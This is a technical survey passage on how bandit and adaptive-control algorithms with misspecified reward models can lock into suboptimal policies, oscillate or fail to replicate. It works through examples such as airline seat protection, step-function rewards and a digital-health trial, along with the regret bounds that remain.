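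*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) begins its history of the problem with Robbins, who warned in 1952 that always playing the arm with the best average may lock in an inferior arm. He proposed trying the arms on a schedule fixed in advance. In 1974, Rothschild asked whether a decision-maker who planned ahead perfectly would avoid the trap. He studied a monopolist who doesn't know the demand for a product, a problem that *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* notes is often analogous to a two-armed bandit. He found that even the optimal policy may fail to identify the best price, because a seller who values present income above future income will at some point stop experimenting. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the analysis to a general class of bandit problems and again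 traced the result to discounting. Stopping is reasonable for a seller who discounts future income, but it is a defect in a greedy algorithm that is supposed to do well in the long run.

Control theorists discovered the defect in a problem where a decision-maker chooses an input each period, observes a noisy output that depends linearly on it, and tries to keep the output at a target. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor simulated a procedure that refits a line by least squares each period and picks the input that would hit the target if the line were exact. They conjectured that the estimates would converge to the true values. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved this with a counterexample in which the inputs can converge to the edge of the permitted range. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance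 Pricing*, proved a similar result for a seller who always charges the price that looks best under the current estimates. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* also reports that least squares estimates can converge to a false value with positive probability, which makes the controller's performance strictly suboptimal.

Keskin and Zeevi show the mechanism in a model with one unknown number, $\theta$. The output is $y_t=\theta x_t+\epsilon_t$, where $x_t$ is the input, the true $\theta$ is 2.5 and the noise $\epsilon_t$ has standard deviation 3. After a first input of 1, the decision-maker sets each input to the current estimate of $\theta$ minus 1. When the estimate is close to 1, the input is close to zero and the output is almost pure noise. The estimate then barely moves, so the next input is also close to zero. In 2,000 simulated runs, about 20% became stuck near an estimate of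 1, and those runs were still stuck after 30,000 periods. When the true $\theta$ instead moved slowly up and down within a fixed range, 20% of the runs still got stuck.

Keskin and Zeevi also prove that these are the only two possible outcomes. The estimate converges to the truth if the accumulated information $\sum_t x_t^2$ grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if the sum stays finite. The running example doesn't fit this division. The algorithm plays A in a quarter of all rounds, so information about A's line grows without limit, and the estimated line converges to $1-2x$, as least-squares theory predicts. The policy is still wrong, so checking whether the data are informative enough to estimate the model would not reveal the problem.

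Incomplete learning is still a practical problem in online retail. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) studies a seller who bids for advertising and estimates how clicks respond to the bid. If zero is the best bid according to the estimates, the seller gets no clicks and learns nothing more about how they respond. Any positive bid is informative in this model, so a single one is enough to restart the learning. But a seller with a misspecified click model might need bids in a particular range, just as the app needs trials of the indoor message on hot days.

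### When the wrong model shapes its own data

Airline seat allocation is an example in which the model is wrong from the outset. An airline that sells the same seats at two fares must decide how many to hold back for customers who will pay the high fare. The standard rule sets this number, called the protection level, from the estimated distribution of high-fare demand. The rule treats that demand as fixed, but some customers who would pay the high fare buy the low one whenever it is available.

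*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) analyses what happens when the airline keeps updating its estimate from its own sales. If it releases more cheap seats, flexible customers buy them and high-fare sales fall. The estimate of high-fare demand then falls too, so the airline protects fewer seats on the next flight. In one example, a plane has 100 seats, the fares are 1 and 0.7, and the optimal protection level is 95. With the initial demand estimate, the wrong model gives a level of 70, a moderate mistake. But if the airline starts at 100 and refits after every flight, the protection level falls over hundreds of flights towards the worst possible value. The journal version (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives general conditions for such a spiral.

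Unlike the decision-maker in Keskin and Zeevi's simulation, the airline never runs short of informative data. Each flight adds new sales figures, but refitting the model to them makes the airline's decisions worse than the original guess. The problem is milder for the greedy algorithm in the running example, where refitting leaves the policy unchanged. In both cases, the model fits the data from the decisions actually made but mispredicts what would happen under other decisions.

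A general theory in economics covers this kind of self-confirmation. A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a pair of an action and a belief. The action is optimal under the belief, and the belief is concentrated on the models in the decision-maker's class that come closest to the truth on the data the action generates. Kullback–Leibler divergence again measures closeness, as in the posterior results of Kleijn and van der Vaart. The action "play A below 0.25", paired with the lines $1-2x$ and 0.5, has this form, as does its mirror image, "play A above 0.75", paired with $2x-1$ and 0.5.

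Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove that when a learner's prior is misspecified, only *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibria can be long-run outcomes. In such an equilibrium, the learner's action is optimal under every model that ties for the best fit to the data the action generates. They also prove that, conversely, if the action is strictly better than the alternatives under all those models, some initial beliefs make it the long-run outcome with probability arbitrarily close to one. The learner's early beliefs, and the early data that shape them, can therefore determine which wrong policy it settles on permanently.

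### When greedy choice succeeds

Greedy algorithms sometimes do correct their mistakes. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) show that with two arms and correctly specified linear rewards, enough variation in the contexts (a condition they call covariate diversity) can provide all the exploration the algorithm needs. Without that condition, the greedy algorithm may still find the optimal policy, but it can fail with positive probability, so its expected regret is linear.

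Slivkins and colleagues give an exact criterion for problems with finitely many contexts, arms and candidate reward functions. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of candidates, which contains the true function $f^*$. Suppose the algorithm followed a suboptimal policy $\pi$ for so long that it knew the policy's expected reward $f^*(x,\pi(x))$ at every context. The policy is *self-identifiable* if this knowledge is enough to rule it out:

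$$\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F\text{ with } f(x,\pi(x))=f^*(x,\pi(x))\text{ at all }x,\quad \pi\text{ is suboptimal under }f.$$

A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal policies are self-identifiable. Otherwise $\mathcal F$ contains a *decoy*, a function $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$ whose optimal policy $\pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is suboptimal under $f^*$, but which agrees with $f^*$ on every action that $\pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ takes. An algorithm that follows $\pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ therefore never collects data that distinguishes $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$ from $f^*$.

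If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's expected regret grows only logarithmically, whatever data it starts from. If there is a decoy, and the algorithm starts with one sample of every arm at every context, there is a positive probability $p_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that it follows the decoy's policy in every later round. With $V(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy and $T_0$ for the number of starting samples, regret is then linear:

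$$\mathbb E[R_t]\ge (t-T_0)\,p_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\mathrm{dec}})\big].$$

The guaranteed value of $p_{\mathrm{dec}}$ can be extremely small, because the proof relies on starting samples that happen to resemble the decoy. Self-identifiability makes the problem easy for almost any method, since every algorithm achieves sublinear regret if it avoids policies that the data have already shown, with high confidence, to be suboptimal.

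Whether decoys exist depends on how far the model class lets the algorithm generalise. If all arms share one coefficient vector and each arm's features vary independently in every direction, the rewards of any single policy determine the whole vector, so there are no decoys. If the class contains every function that doesn't change too fast between neighbouring contexts, decoys exist for almost all problems. Slivkins and colleagues take this to suggest that the greedy algorithm needs varied contexts and a parametric model that supports precise inferences about arms far from the sampled ones to succeed. Such inferences are sound if the model is right, but a wrong model can lead to errors such as the prediction of $-1$ at $x=1$.

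The whole characterisation assumes realizability, $f^* \in \mathcal F$, but the half about failure hardly needs it. Suppose the contexts of the running example are replaced by a fine grid and $\mathcal F$ consists of pairs of lines. In every context, the pair $1-2x$ and 0.5 correctly predicts the reward of the action its own policy chooses, yet that policy is suboptimal. The pair is therefore a decoy in every respect except that $\mathcal F$ does not contain $f^*$. Once the observed averages lie close enough to such a pair, least squares selects it, and its policy generates more data that agree with it. None of these steps requires realizability. The failure does not depend on unlucky samples in this example either, because none of the 50 starting observations of A come from the right half.

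The guarantee of success, by contrast, does need realizability. Its proof relies on $f^*$ fitting the accumulated data well, so that a candidate with wrong rewards for a frequently used policy eventually fits worse than $f^*$. If $f^*$ is not a candidate, the best-fitting function may be wrong in many places. The condition for self-identifiability can also become vacuous. If A's true reward curves very slightly on $[0,0.25]$, no straight line matches it exactly there, so no pair of lines agrees with the truth on the policy "play A below 0.25". The condition then holds for that policy only because there is no function to check, yet the greedy algorithm still settles close to that policy.

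## Can data from a good policy make the model worse?

The greedy algorithm in the running example stops changing its policy because each refit yields the same policy that produced the data. In other problems, the refit changes the policy, the new policy changes the data, and the model can get worse soon after it starts to produce a good policy.

The cause is that an arm's regression weights each context by how often the algorithm plays the arm there. If a policy gives arm $a$ the propensity $\pi(a\mid x)$, then with enough data the arm's coefficients approach

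$$\theta_a(\pi)=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(f^*(x,a)-x^\top\theta\big)^2\Big].$$

The propensities matter only if the true reward is not linear. Guo and Xu point out that the best line's errors then average to zero over all arriving contexts, but generally not when the propensities weight those contexts unequally. The best lines therefore depend on the policy that generated the data, and choosing actions according to those lines may produce a different policy.

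### A step function and a straight line

In 2020, Krishnamurthy and colleagues illustrated the problem with two arms and a context $x$ drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 when $x>0.5$ and 0 otherwise, and arm 2 always gives 0.5. The optimal policy plays arm 1 when $x>0.5$ and arm 2 otherwise, for an average reward of 0.75 per round. The reward model is again a separate straight line for each arm, so it can represent arm 2's reward exactly but not arm 1's.

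Suppose the algorithm starts by choosing arms at random. Arm 1's rewards then average 0.5, their covariance with $x$ is $0.375-0.25=0.125$, and the variance of $x$ is $1/12$. The slope is therefore 1.5, and the fitted line approaches

$$\hat f(x,1)=-0.25+1.5x.$$

This line is off by up to 0.5 near the step, but it crosses arm 2's reward of 0.5 at exactly $x=0.5$, so the misspecified model still induces the optimal policy.

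If the algorithm adopts this policy, all new observations of arm 1 come from the right half, where its reward is always 1. The best line for these observations alone is flat at 1. It fits them perfectly but also predicts a reward of 1 on the left half, where arm 1's reward is always 0. An algorithm that used this line would play arm 1 everywhere and get an average reward of 0.5 per round, no more than it got by choosing at random.

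LinUCB changes more slowly because it fits its lines to all the data collected so far. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran it 100 times on this problem, with a noise variance of 0.01, and updated the model after every 100 observations. After a few hundred observations, the fitted lines were close to the best linear approximations and the regret per period was small. The regret then rose again as observations from the right half came to dominate arm 1's data.

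A short calculation shows where this drift should end. Suppose the confidence widths have become negligible and the algorithm plays arm 1 above some cut-off $c<0.5$. Arm 1's contexts are then uniform on $[c,1]$, where its average reward is $0.5/(1-c)$ and its best line has slope $(1.5-3c)/(1-c)^3$. The policy reproduces itself if this line equals 0.5 at $x=c$, which simplifies to

$$c^2-4c+1.5=0,\qquad c=2-\sqrt{2.5}\approx0.419.$$

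New data move the cut-off toward 0.419 from either side. An algorithm that pools all its data therefore ends up playing arm 1 between 0.419 and 0.5, where it earns nothing instead of 0.5. It loses an average of about 0.04 in reward per round for as long as it runs, whereas the policy it had after a few hundred observations lost almost none.

Here the line overestimates arm 1 just below the step, even though the algorithm tries the arm there and receives rewards near zero. Those rewards keep the cut-off from falling further, but a straight line cannot fit both them and the many rewards of 1. In the running example, by contrast, the line underestimates an arm where the algorithm never tries it.

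### An algorithm that swings back and forth

Discarding old data makes the feedback more violent. FALCON+, the regression-based algorithm from *Bypassing the Monster*, works in epochs, each about twice as long as the one before, and fits its model only to data from the previous epoch. If $\hat a$ is the arm with the highest prediction in context $x$, every other arm gets the propensity

$$p_m(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma_m\big[\hat f_m(x,\hat a)-\hat f_m(x,a)\big]},$$

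and $\hat a$ gets the rest. The parameter $\gamma_m$ grows with the square root of the previous epoch's length, so the algorithm explores less and less.

In 2021, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran FALCON+ 50 times on the step function, now with a noise variance of 1. For about seven epochs $\gamma_m$ was small, the algorithm chose almost at random, and the fitted lines stayed near the best linear approximations. The run then went through a cycle:

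1. In epoch 8, $\gamma_m$ was large enough for the algorithm to follow its model closely, and it chose almost optimally.
2. Arm 1's data from epoch 8 therefore came mostly from the right half, so the model for epoch 9 was far from the best linear approximation, and the algorithm made many mistakes.
3. These mistakes included playing arm 1 on the left half. The data from epoch 9 were more balanced, and the model for epoch 10 was good again.
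4. By then $\gamma_m$ was larger still, so the algorithm followed the good model even more closely and skewed the next epoch's data even more.

In individual runs, regret jumped between very low and very high from epoch to epoch. The average over the 50 runs fell at first and later rose.

The exploration that FALCON+ retains is too weak to stop the cycle, and the next model gets worse as the algorithm approaches the optimal policy. If arm 1 has a propensity of 10% in the left half and 90% in the right, its best line crosses 0.5 at about $x=0.31$, which is already a poor cut-off. With propensities of 1% and 99%, the line stays above 0.5 everywhere, so the next model favours arm 1 in every context.

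An algorithm that refits only to the latest batch moves away from the self-reproducing cut-off of 0.419, even from a nearby start. If the cut-off begins at 0.43, it moves to 0.38, then to 0.48, and then the algorithm plays arm 1 everywhere. With exact fits and no exploration, the algorithm would then alternate between the optimal policy and one that loses 0.25 per round. Pooling old and new data damps these swings and leaves the smaller, steady loss of 0.04.

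Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that an algorithm with a misspecified model must limit how much it exploits that model. They repair the FALCON algorithm in two ways to do this. Epsilon-FALCON keeps the model close to a fit on randomly assigned data, and Safe-FALCON returns to an earlier policy when rewards drop.

### A small average error is no protection

The step function is badly misspecified: the root mean squared error of arm 1's best line is 0.25. One might hope that a nearly correct model would be safe. The family of problems in which LinUCB's intervals close around a constant prediction of 1 shows that this is not so. The family depends on a number $\theta$ between 0 and 0.05. Contexts are again uniform, and the expected rewards are

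$$f^*(x,1)=\begin{cases}0.1 & x\le 1-\theta\\ 1 & x>1-\theta\end{cases},\qquad f^*(x,2)=1+m_\theta x.$$

Krishnamurthy and colleagues choose the negative slope $m_\theta$ so that arm 2's reward meets arm 1's best line at $x=1-\theta$. The lines fitted to randomly assigned data therefore give the optimal policy, which plays arm 2 everywhere except in the narrow strip on the right.

Arm 2's reward is linear, so the only approximation error is arm 1's. Averaged over contexts and over the two arms, the squared error of the best linear model satisfies

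$$b\le\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\big[(0.1-f^*(x,1))^2\big]\le\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the constant 0.1 is one of the lines available for arm 1, so the best line must do at least as well.

The optimal policy's own data, however, give arm 1 the flat line at 1, which is above arm 2's reward at every $x>0$. The resulting policy always plays arm 1, and its regret per round is at least

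$$\tfrac12(1-\theta)(1-0.1)\ge0.4275.$$

For $\theta=0.05$, the average reward falls from about 0.65 to 0.145. As $\theta$ shrinks to zero, the model's average error also goes to zero, but the loss in reward stays near 0.45. The average error is small only because the strip is small, and the optimal policy plays arm 1 only in the strip.

The result assumes data from the optimal policy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues extend it to the policy that FALCON would induce, but it does not show that LinUCB or FALCON would lose 0.4275 in every round. Always playing arm 1 would soon produce many rewards of about 0.1, which would pull the fitted line back down. For a greedy algorithm that pools its data, repeating the earlier calculation with $\theta=0.05$ gives an eventual cut-off of about 0.934 instead of 0.95 and a loss of less than 0.003 per round. An algorithm that refits only to the latest batch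 could return to the bad policy repeatedly. The long-run harm from misspecification thus depends heavily on how the algorithm uses old data.

### Two outcomes from the same starting point

The feedback can also reinforce whatever policy the algorithm adopts early on. Guo and Xu demonstrate this with two equally likely contexts, $x=-4$ and $x=1$, and two arms whose rewards don't depend on the context. The good arm has a mean reward of $1/2$ and the poor arm $1/12$. The model for each arm is a line through the origin, $\theta_a x$.

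Such a line cannot represent a constant reward. If an arm with constant reward $\mu$ has a share $p$ of its trials at $x=-4$, least squares gives it the slope

$$\theta=\mu\,\frac{-4p+(1-p)}{16p+(1-p)}=\mu\,\frac{1-5p}{1+15p}.$$

The slope is positive if fewer than a fifth of the trials were at $x=-4$ and negative if more were. The line fitted for an arm therefore depends on where the algorithm has mostly played that arm.

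The decision rule then sends the arm back to the same place. Without a confidence bonus, the algorithm prefers the arm with the larger slope at $x=1$ and the arm with the smaller slope at $x=-4$. Guo and Xu used LinUCB with a minimum propensity of 0.01 for each arm. Once the bonus has faded, this leaves two self-reinforcing outcomes:

| | Good arm mostly at $x=1$ | Good arm mostly at $x=-4$ |
|---|---|---|
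| Slope of the good arm | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Slope of the poor arm | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Predictions at $x=-4$ (good, poor) | −1.65, 0.08 | 0.50, −0.28 |
| Predictions at $x=1$ (good, poor) | 0.41, −0.02 | −0.12, 0.07 |

In each column, the model ranks the good arm above the poor arm in one context and below it in the other. If the first trials of the good arm happen to fall mostly on $x=1$, its estimated slope becomes positive, the algorithm avoids it at $x=-4$, and later trials keep the slope positive. In 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps each, the estimated slopes and the propensities at $x=-4$ clustered around two separate values. When Guo and Xu assigned arms at random instead, the estimates formed a single cluster.

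In both outcomes, the algorithm plays each arm half the time and earns about 0.29 per round, the same as choosing by coin toss, whereas always playing the good arm would earn 0.5. The minimum propensity of 1% keeps every arm producing data in both contexts, but too little to change the sign of a slope. The algorithm has plenty of observations that contradict its predictions, so the failure comes from the model's form and the weighting. A model with an intercept would fit both arms correctly.

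The two outcomes also complicate analysis of the data after the experiment. A researcher might want to estimate the good arm's best linear approximation over all arriving contexts, which has a slope of $-0.088$. An ordinary regression on the collected data would give a slope of about 0.41 in some runs and $-0.12$ in others, and more data would not remove the difference.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the average error, but the weighted estimate can still have an irregular distribution because its variance depends on the propensities, which depend on the outcome the run has reached. With a noise variance of 1, for example, the variance of the good arm's estimated slope would be about 11 times larger in the first column of the table than in the second. Guo and Xu find that the estimates across runs follow a mixture of distributions, which differs clearly from the single normal distribution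 that the usual confidence interval assumes. Earlier work had attributed such departures to extremely large weights. In this example no weight can exceed 100, so the cause is that the policy doesn't converge to the same limit in every run.

In other problems the estimates may never converge. Guo and Xu prove that if the propensities are always positive and change continuously with the estimates, ridge estimates cannot converge unless some set of coefficients reproduces itself, as the two columns of the table do. They also design two environments in which ridge estimates oscillate or approach several limits under rules such as LinUCB. The reward in these environments is linear in the true context, and the model is misspecified only because the algorithm observes the context with errors.

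### When a repeated trial gives a different answer

Suppose the health app in the running example starts with data from the optimal policy, which sends the indoor message, arm A, when $x$ is below 0.25 or above 0.75. A's rewards on these two intervals average 0.75 and are symmetric around $x=0.5$, so the fitted line is flat at 0.75. This is above B's reward of 0.5 everywhere, so the app sends message A to everyone, and its average reward falls from 0.625 to 0.5.

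If the app now refits to the new data only, A's best line is flat at 0.5, which ties with B, and noise breaks the tie. If the estimated line slopes down and crosses 0.5, the app plays A to the left of the crossing, and the cut-off settles at 0.25 within two more refits. If the line slopes up and crosses 0.5, the app ends up playing A only above 0.75. If the whole line lies above 0.5, the app tries A everywhere again, and if the whole line lies below, it abandons A. Apps that start with the same good data can therefore end up sending opposite messages on cold and hot days.

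Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, prove that such ties can make the results of a clinical trial impossible to replicate, however many people take part. In their example, an algorithm decides twice for each of $n$ participants whether to give a treatment. The context $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the treatment changes the expected reward by

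$$\tau(x)=\tfrac13-2x+2x^2.$$

The treatment helps when $x$ is near 0 or 1 and harms when $x$ is near the middle. Its average effect is zero, and the curve is symmetric, so its best linear approximation is zero at every $x$.

At the first decision, the algorithm treats each participant with probability 1/2. It then fits a line to the treatment effect, pooling the data from all participants. At the second decision, it uses epsilon-greedy, so it mostly treats participants whose fitted effect is positive. The best line is zero, so the fitted line is entirely estimation error. A larger trial brings the fitted line closer to zero, but the policy depends only on the line's sign, which remains random at any sample size.

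After the trial, the researchers fit the same kind of line to the data from both decisions. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and the algorithm happens to treat the left half at the second decision. Three quarters of the treated observations then come from the left half, and the fitted treatment effect has a slope of about $-0.15$. If the algorithm had treated the right half instead, the slope would be about $+0.15$. With a million participants and a noise variance of 1, each slope would be about 28 standard errors from zero. Researchers who repeated the trial could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the treatment works better or worse as $x$ increases, with great confidence each time.

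Zhang and colleagues prove the general result for every $\varepsilon<0.5$. As $n$ grows, the estimated intercept of the treatment effect stays above some positive number in a fixed fraction of trials and below the corresponding negative number in another fixed fraction. In their simulations, increasing the number of participants from 100,000 to 1,000,000 barely reduced the spread of the estimates across trials.

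The proof uses an exact tie, which would be rare in practice, but only the fitted lines need to tie. In the example, the true effect is as large as $1/3$ at the ends of the range, so the decision matters a great deal to individual participants even though the model estimates no difference. Zhang and colleagues add that common algorithms can also fail to replicate when the best two actions are merely close in value. Guo and Xu's example needs no tie because the feedback keeps the two outcomes apart.

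Zhang and colleagues call a bandit algorithm *replicable* if the policies it learns in two independent repetitions of a trial become arbitrarily close, with high probability, as the number of participants grows. They prove that least-squares estimates under a replicable algorithm converge to a single value even if the model is wrong, given enough exploration and some regularity conditions. Epsilon-greedy and standard Thompson sampling can fail to be replicable because their policies may jump when an estimate changes sign. Algorithms whose action probabilities change smoothly with the estimates are generally replicable.

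The effect on confidence intervals can be severe. In one simulation, each participant faced 50 decisions, and the reward depended on how much treatment the person had recently received. The algorithm's model ignored this dependence. Under epsilon-greedy, nominal 95% intervals for the average reward contained the true value in 61.1% of trials with 100 participants and 23.1% of trials with 1,000. The intervals shrank as the trial grew, but the differences between repetitions shrank much more slowly. Under a smooth rule, the intervals contained the true value in 95.0% of the smaller trials and 93.8% of the larger ones, but the rule earned less than half as much reward as epsilon-greedy.

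Some realistic problems don't have this defect. Zhang and colleagues also built a simulation from pilot data of Oralytics, a series of trials in which an app prompts people to brush their teeth. In that simulation, the intervals under epsilon-greedy covered the true average in 95.1% of repetitions, and the two rules earned almost the same reward. So whether epsilon-greedy gives replicable results may depend on features of the environment that researchers don't know when they choose the algorithm.

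## What guarantees remain when the reward model is wrong?

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, studied bandits without contexts, in which each arm has its own fixed list of $d$ features. They proved that if an algorithm has the best possible guarantee for a linear model, meaning expected regret of at most order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, whenever the arms' expected rewards are linear in their features, then its regret grows linearly with $T$ on some problem where a single arm departs from the linear pattern.

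The proof starts from a linear problem with about $\sqrt T$ arms. Low regret leaves the algorithm only about $\sqrt T$ rounds for inferior arms, so at least one of them gets at most a few trials, however large $T$ is. The proof then raises that arm's reward until it is the best. The algorithm can detect the change only by playing the arm, and with a probability that doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, its few trials fail to reveal it. In that case, the algorithm keeps avoiding the best arm. It learns linear problems quickly because it infers most arms' rewards from those of other arms, and it can't also check every inference.

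A misspecified reward model can cause failure even with only two arms. Ghosh and colleagues consider OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB, with a single feature that equals 1 for one arm and 2 for the other, so the model predicts rewards of $\theta$ and $2\theta$. If the true rewards are, for example, $-1$ and $-0.5$, every fit gives a negative $\theta$ and ranks the first arm higher, although the second has the higher reward. Once the confidence widths are small, the algorithm plays the wrong arm forever.

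The proposed algorithm tests for linearity before relying on it. It samples $d+1$ arms and checks whether the rewards of $d$ of them predict the reward of the remaining one. If they do, it runs OFUL. Otherwise it ignores the features and runs a standard bandit algorithm, with regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$ for $N$ arms. The test works when most arms depart from the linear pattern, but it misses a single arm that does so unless that arm is in the sample. A similar test in the running example would pass if all its data came from cold and mild days. Switching to a standard bandit algorithm would not help there either, because always playing A and always playing B both earn 0.5.

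### The price of a worst-case error

Other guarantees allow for some linear regret and limit its size. Let $\epsilon$ be the worst-case error of the best linear model, so that some linear function is within $\epsilon$ of the true expected reward for every context and arm. The standard bound, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$R_T\lesssim d\sqrt T+\epsilon\sqrt d\,T.$$

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves a bound of this kind for a fixed set of arms. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) extends it to contextual problems in which the algorithm doesn't know $\epsilon$.

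The term $d\sqrt T$ is the loss from learning the coefficients, and per round it shrinks as $d/\sqrt T$. The term $\epsilon\sqrt d\,T$ is the loss from using the wrong model, which is up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in every round. With 20 features and an error of 0.01, that is about 0.045 per round. The two terms are equal at $T=d/\epsilon^2$, here 200,000 rounds, and after that more data improve the guarantee very little. If the error is 0.1, the loss from the wrong model is 0.45 per round and the terms are equal after 2,000 rounds.

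The bound is useless for the running example. The line that minimises the worst-case error for A is flat at 0.5, which gives $\epsilon=0.5$. The two lines have four coefficients in total, so the bound on the loss is about 1 per round, whereas choosing the worse arm in every context would lose only 0.25.

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the way least squares combines errors. Suppose the algorithm gives each feature vector $a$ a share $\rho(a)$ of its trials, and let $G=\sum_a\rho(a)\,aa^\top$. If the true reward differs from a linear function by $\Delta_a$ at $a$, then, leaving noise aside, the fitted prediction at $b$ differs from the same linear function by

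$$\Big|\sum_a\rho(a)\,\Delta_a\,b^\top G^{-1}a\Big|\le\epsilon\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}.$$

A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that some choice of shares keeps the square root to at most $\sqrt d$ for every $b$, so the small factor depends on placing the trials well.

For a line with an intercept, the square root equals $\sqrt{1+k^2}$, the same distance factor as in the standard error. If half of A's trials are at $x=0$ and half at $x=1$, the factor is at most $\sqrt2$ anywhere on the range. At $x=1$, the factor is 5.3 if the trials are spread over $[0,0.5]$ and 12.2 if they are spread over only $[0,0.25]$. Unlike the standard error, the resulting bound on the error does not shrink as the number of trials grows.

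An algorithm that knows $\epsilon$ can add this amount to its confidence width, which can make it explore where it would otherwise be falsely certain. With the greedy policy's data from the running example (A tried on $[0,0.25]$ and B on the rest) and $\epsilon=0.5$ for both arms, A's upper bound at $x=1$ is $-1+0.5\times12.2\approx5.1$, and B's is $0.5+0.5\times2=1.5$. The algorithm would play A there, however many observations it had from cold days. If $\epsilon$ is set below about 0.15, B's upper bound is higher and the algorithm never tries A on a hot day. Lattimore and colleagues show that ordinary LinUCB does not adapt to misspecification in contextual problems, and they propose a larger bonus that requires knowing $\epsilon$.

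### Why the price is unavoidable

The matching lower bound uses a problem with one good arm among many that are hard to tell apart with a linear model. A high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each arm $i$ has one of these vectors, $a_i$, as its features. The good arm has reward $\delta$ and all the others have reward zero. If arm $i$ is the good one, the coefficient vector $\theta=\delta a_i$ predicts exactly $\delta$ for it and close to zero for the rest. So whichever arm is good, the rewards are within $\epsilon$ of a linear function if the vectors are close enough to perpendicular. A trial of any other arm returns zero and rules out only that arm, so finding the good one takes about half as many trials as there are arms.

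Lattimore and colleagues show that the number of trials needed can be at least

$$\frac12\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}\Big)^2\right).$$

With $d = 801$ features, finding an arm within $2\epsilon$ of the best can take 36 billion trials, even without noise. About 6,100 well-chosen trials are enough to find one within about $82\epsilon$. An efficient algorithm therefore cannot avoid a loss of order $\epsilon\sqrt d$. When there are only a few arms, the algorithm can try them all, and Foster and colleagues give a version for $K$ arms in which $\epsilon\sqrt K\,T$ replaces $\epsilon\sqrt d\,T$.

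In ordinary prediction, where training and test cases come from the same distribution, the mean squared error of least squares is of order $d/n+\epsilon^2$, so $d$ does not multiply the misspecification. A bandit algorithm can do worse because it picks the arm with the highest prediction, which may be the one with the largest error.

### Averaging over contexts but not over arms

A worst-case error can be large because of a few rare contexts. Foster and colleagues therefore average the squared error over contexts, but keep the worst arm in each:

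$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{avg}}^2=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\max_a\big(f(x_t,a)-f^*(x_t,a)\big)^2.$$

Averaging over arms as well would hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model is wrong by 1 for the best arm and exact for the other 999. The mean squared error is only 0.001 when arms are chosen uniformly at random, but an algorithm that learns to play the best arm would face an error of 1 in nearly every round.

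Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) instead take the worst case over the ways the algorithm might assign arms. For propensities $p$, the best model has mean squared error $\min_f\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[(f-f^*)^2]$. Their measure $B$ is the largest such error over all propensities that depend on the context only through some model in $\mathcal F$. Since the propensities change as the algorithm learns, a guarantee needs an error bound that holds for all of them.

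A good fit to the algorithm's own data is still not enough to rank policies. Suppose the algorithm collected its data with propensities $p$ and wants to predict the value of another policy $\pi$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_x\big|\hat f(x,\pi(x))-f^*(x,\pi(x))\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac1{p(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]}.$$

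The second square root is about $\sqrt B$ once there are enough data. The first is $\sqrt K$ if the algorithm assigns arms uniformly at random, which explains the typical regret of $\sqrt{KB}$ per round. If in some contexts the algorithm never plays the arm that $\pi$ would choose, the first square root is infinite and the model's good fit implies nothing about $\pi$.

A tiny average error can accompany a large loss in the problems where one arm has reward 1 only in a narrow strip of contexts. Suppose the strip holds 0.1% of contexts. Any line then has a worst-case error of at least 0.45, because the reward jumps at the edge of the strip. The average error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is at most 0.028, and multiplying by $\sqrt2$ for two arms bounds the loss from misspecification at about 0.04 per round, up to constants. Yet a model fitted to the optimal policy's data leads to a loss of at least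 0.449. The smaller bound doesn't cover this model because it applies only to algorithms that keep trying both arms in every context.

### When a wrong model is harmless

The bounds above describe the worst case for a given model error. On many problems, a wrong model does not reduce long-run reward because it still ranks the arms correctly.

One condition compares the error with the *gap*, the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the next best. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, let $\Delta$ be the smallest positive gap in any context. Up to logarithmic factors, they find a threshold at

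$$\epsilon\approx\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt d}.$$

Below the threshold, an algorithm can, with high probability, learn the optimal policy with total regret of order $d^2/\Delta$, which does not grow with $T$. The same construction with nearly perpendicular vectors gives problems above the threshold that no algorithm can learn efficiently.

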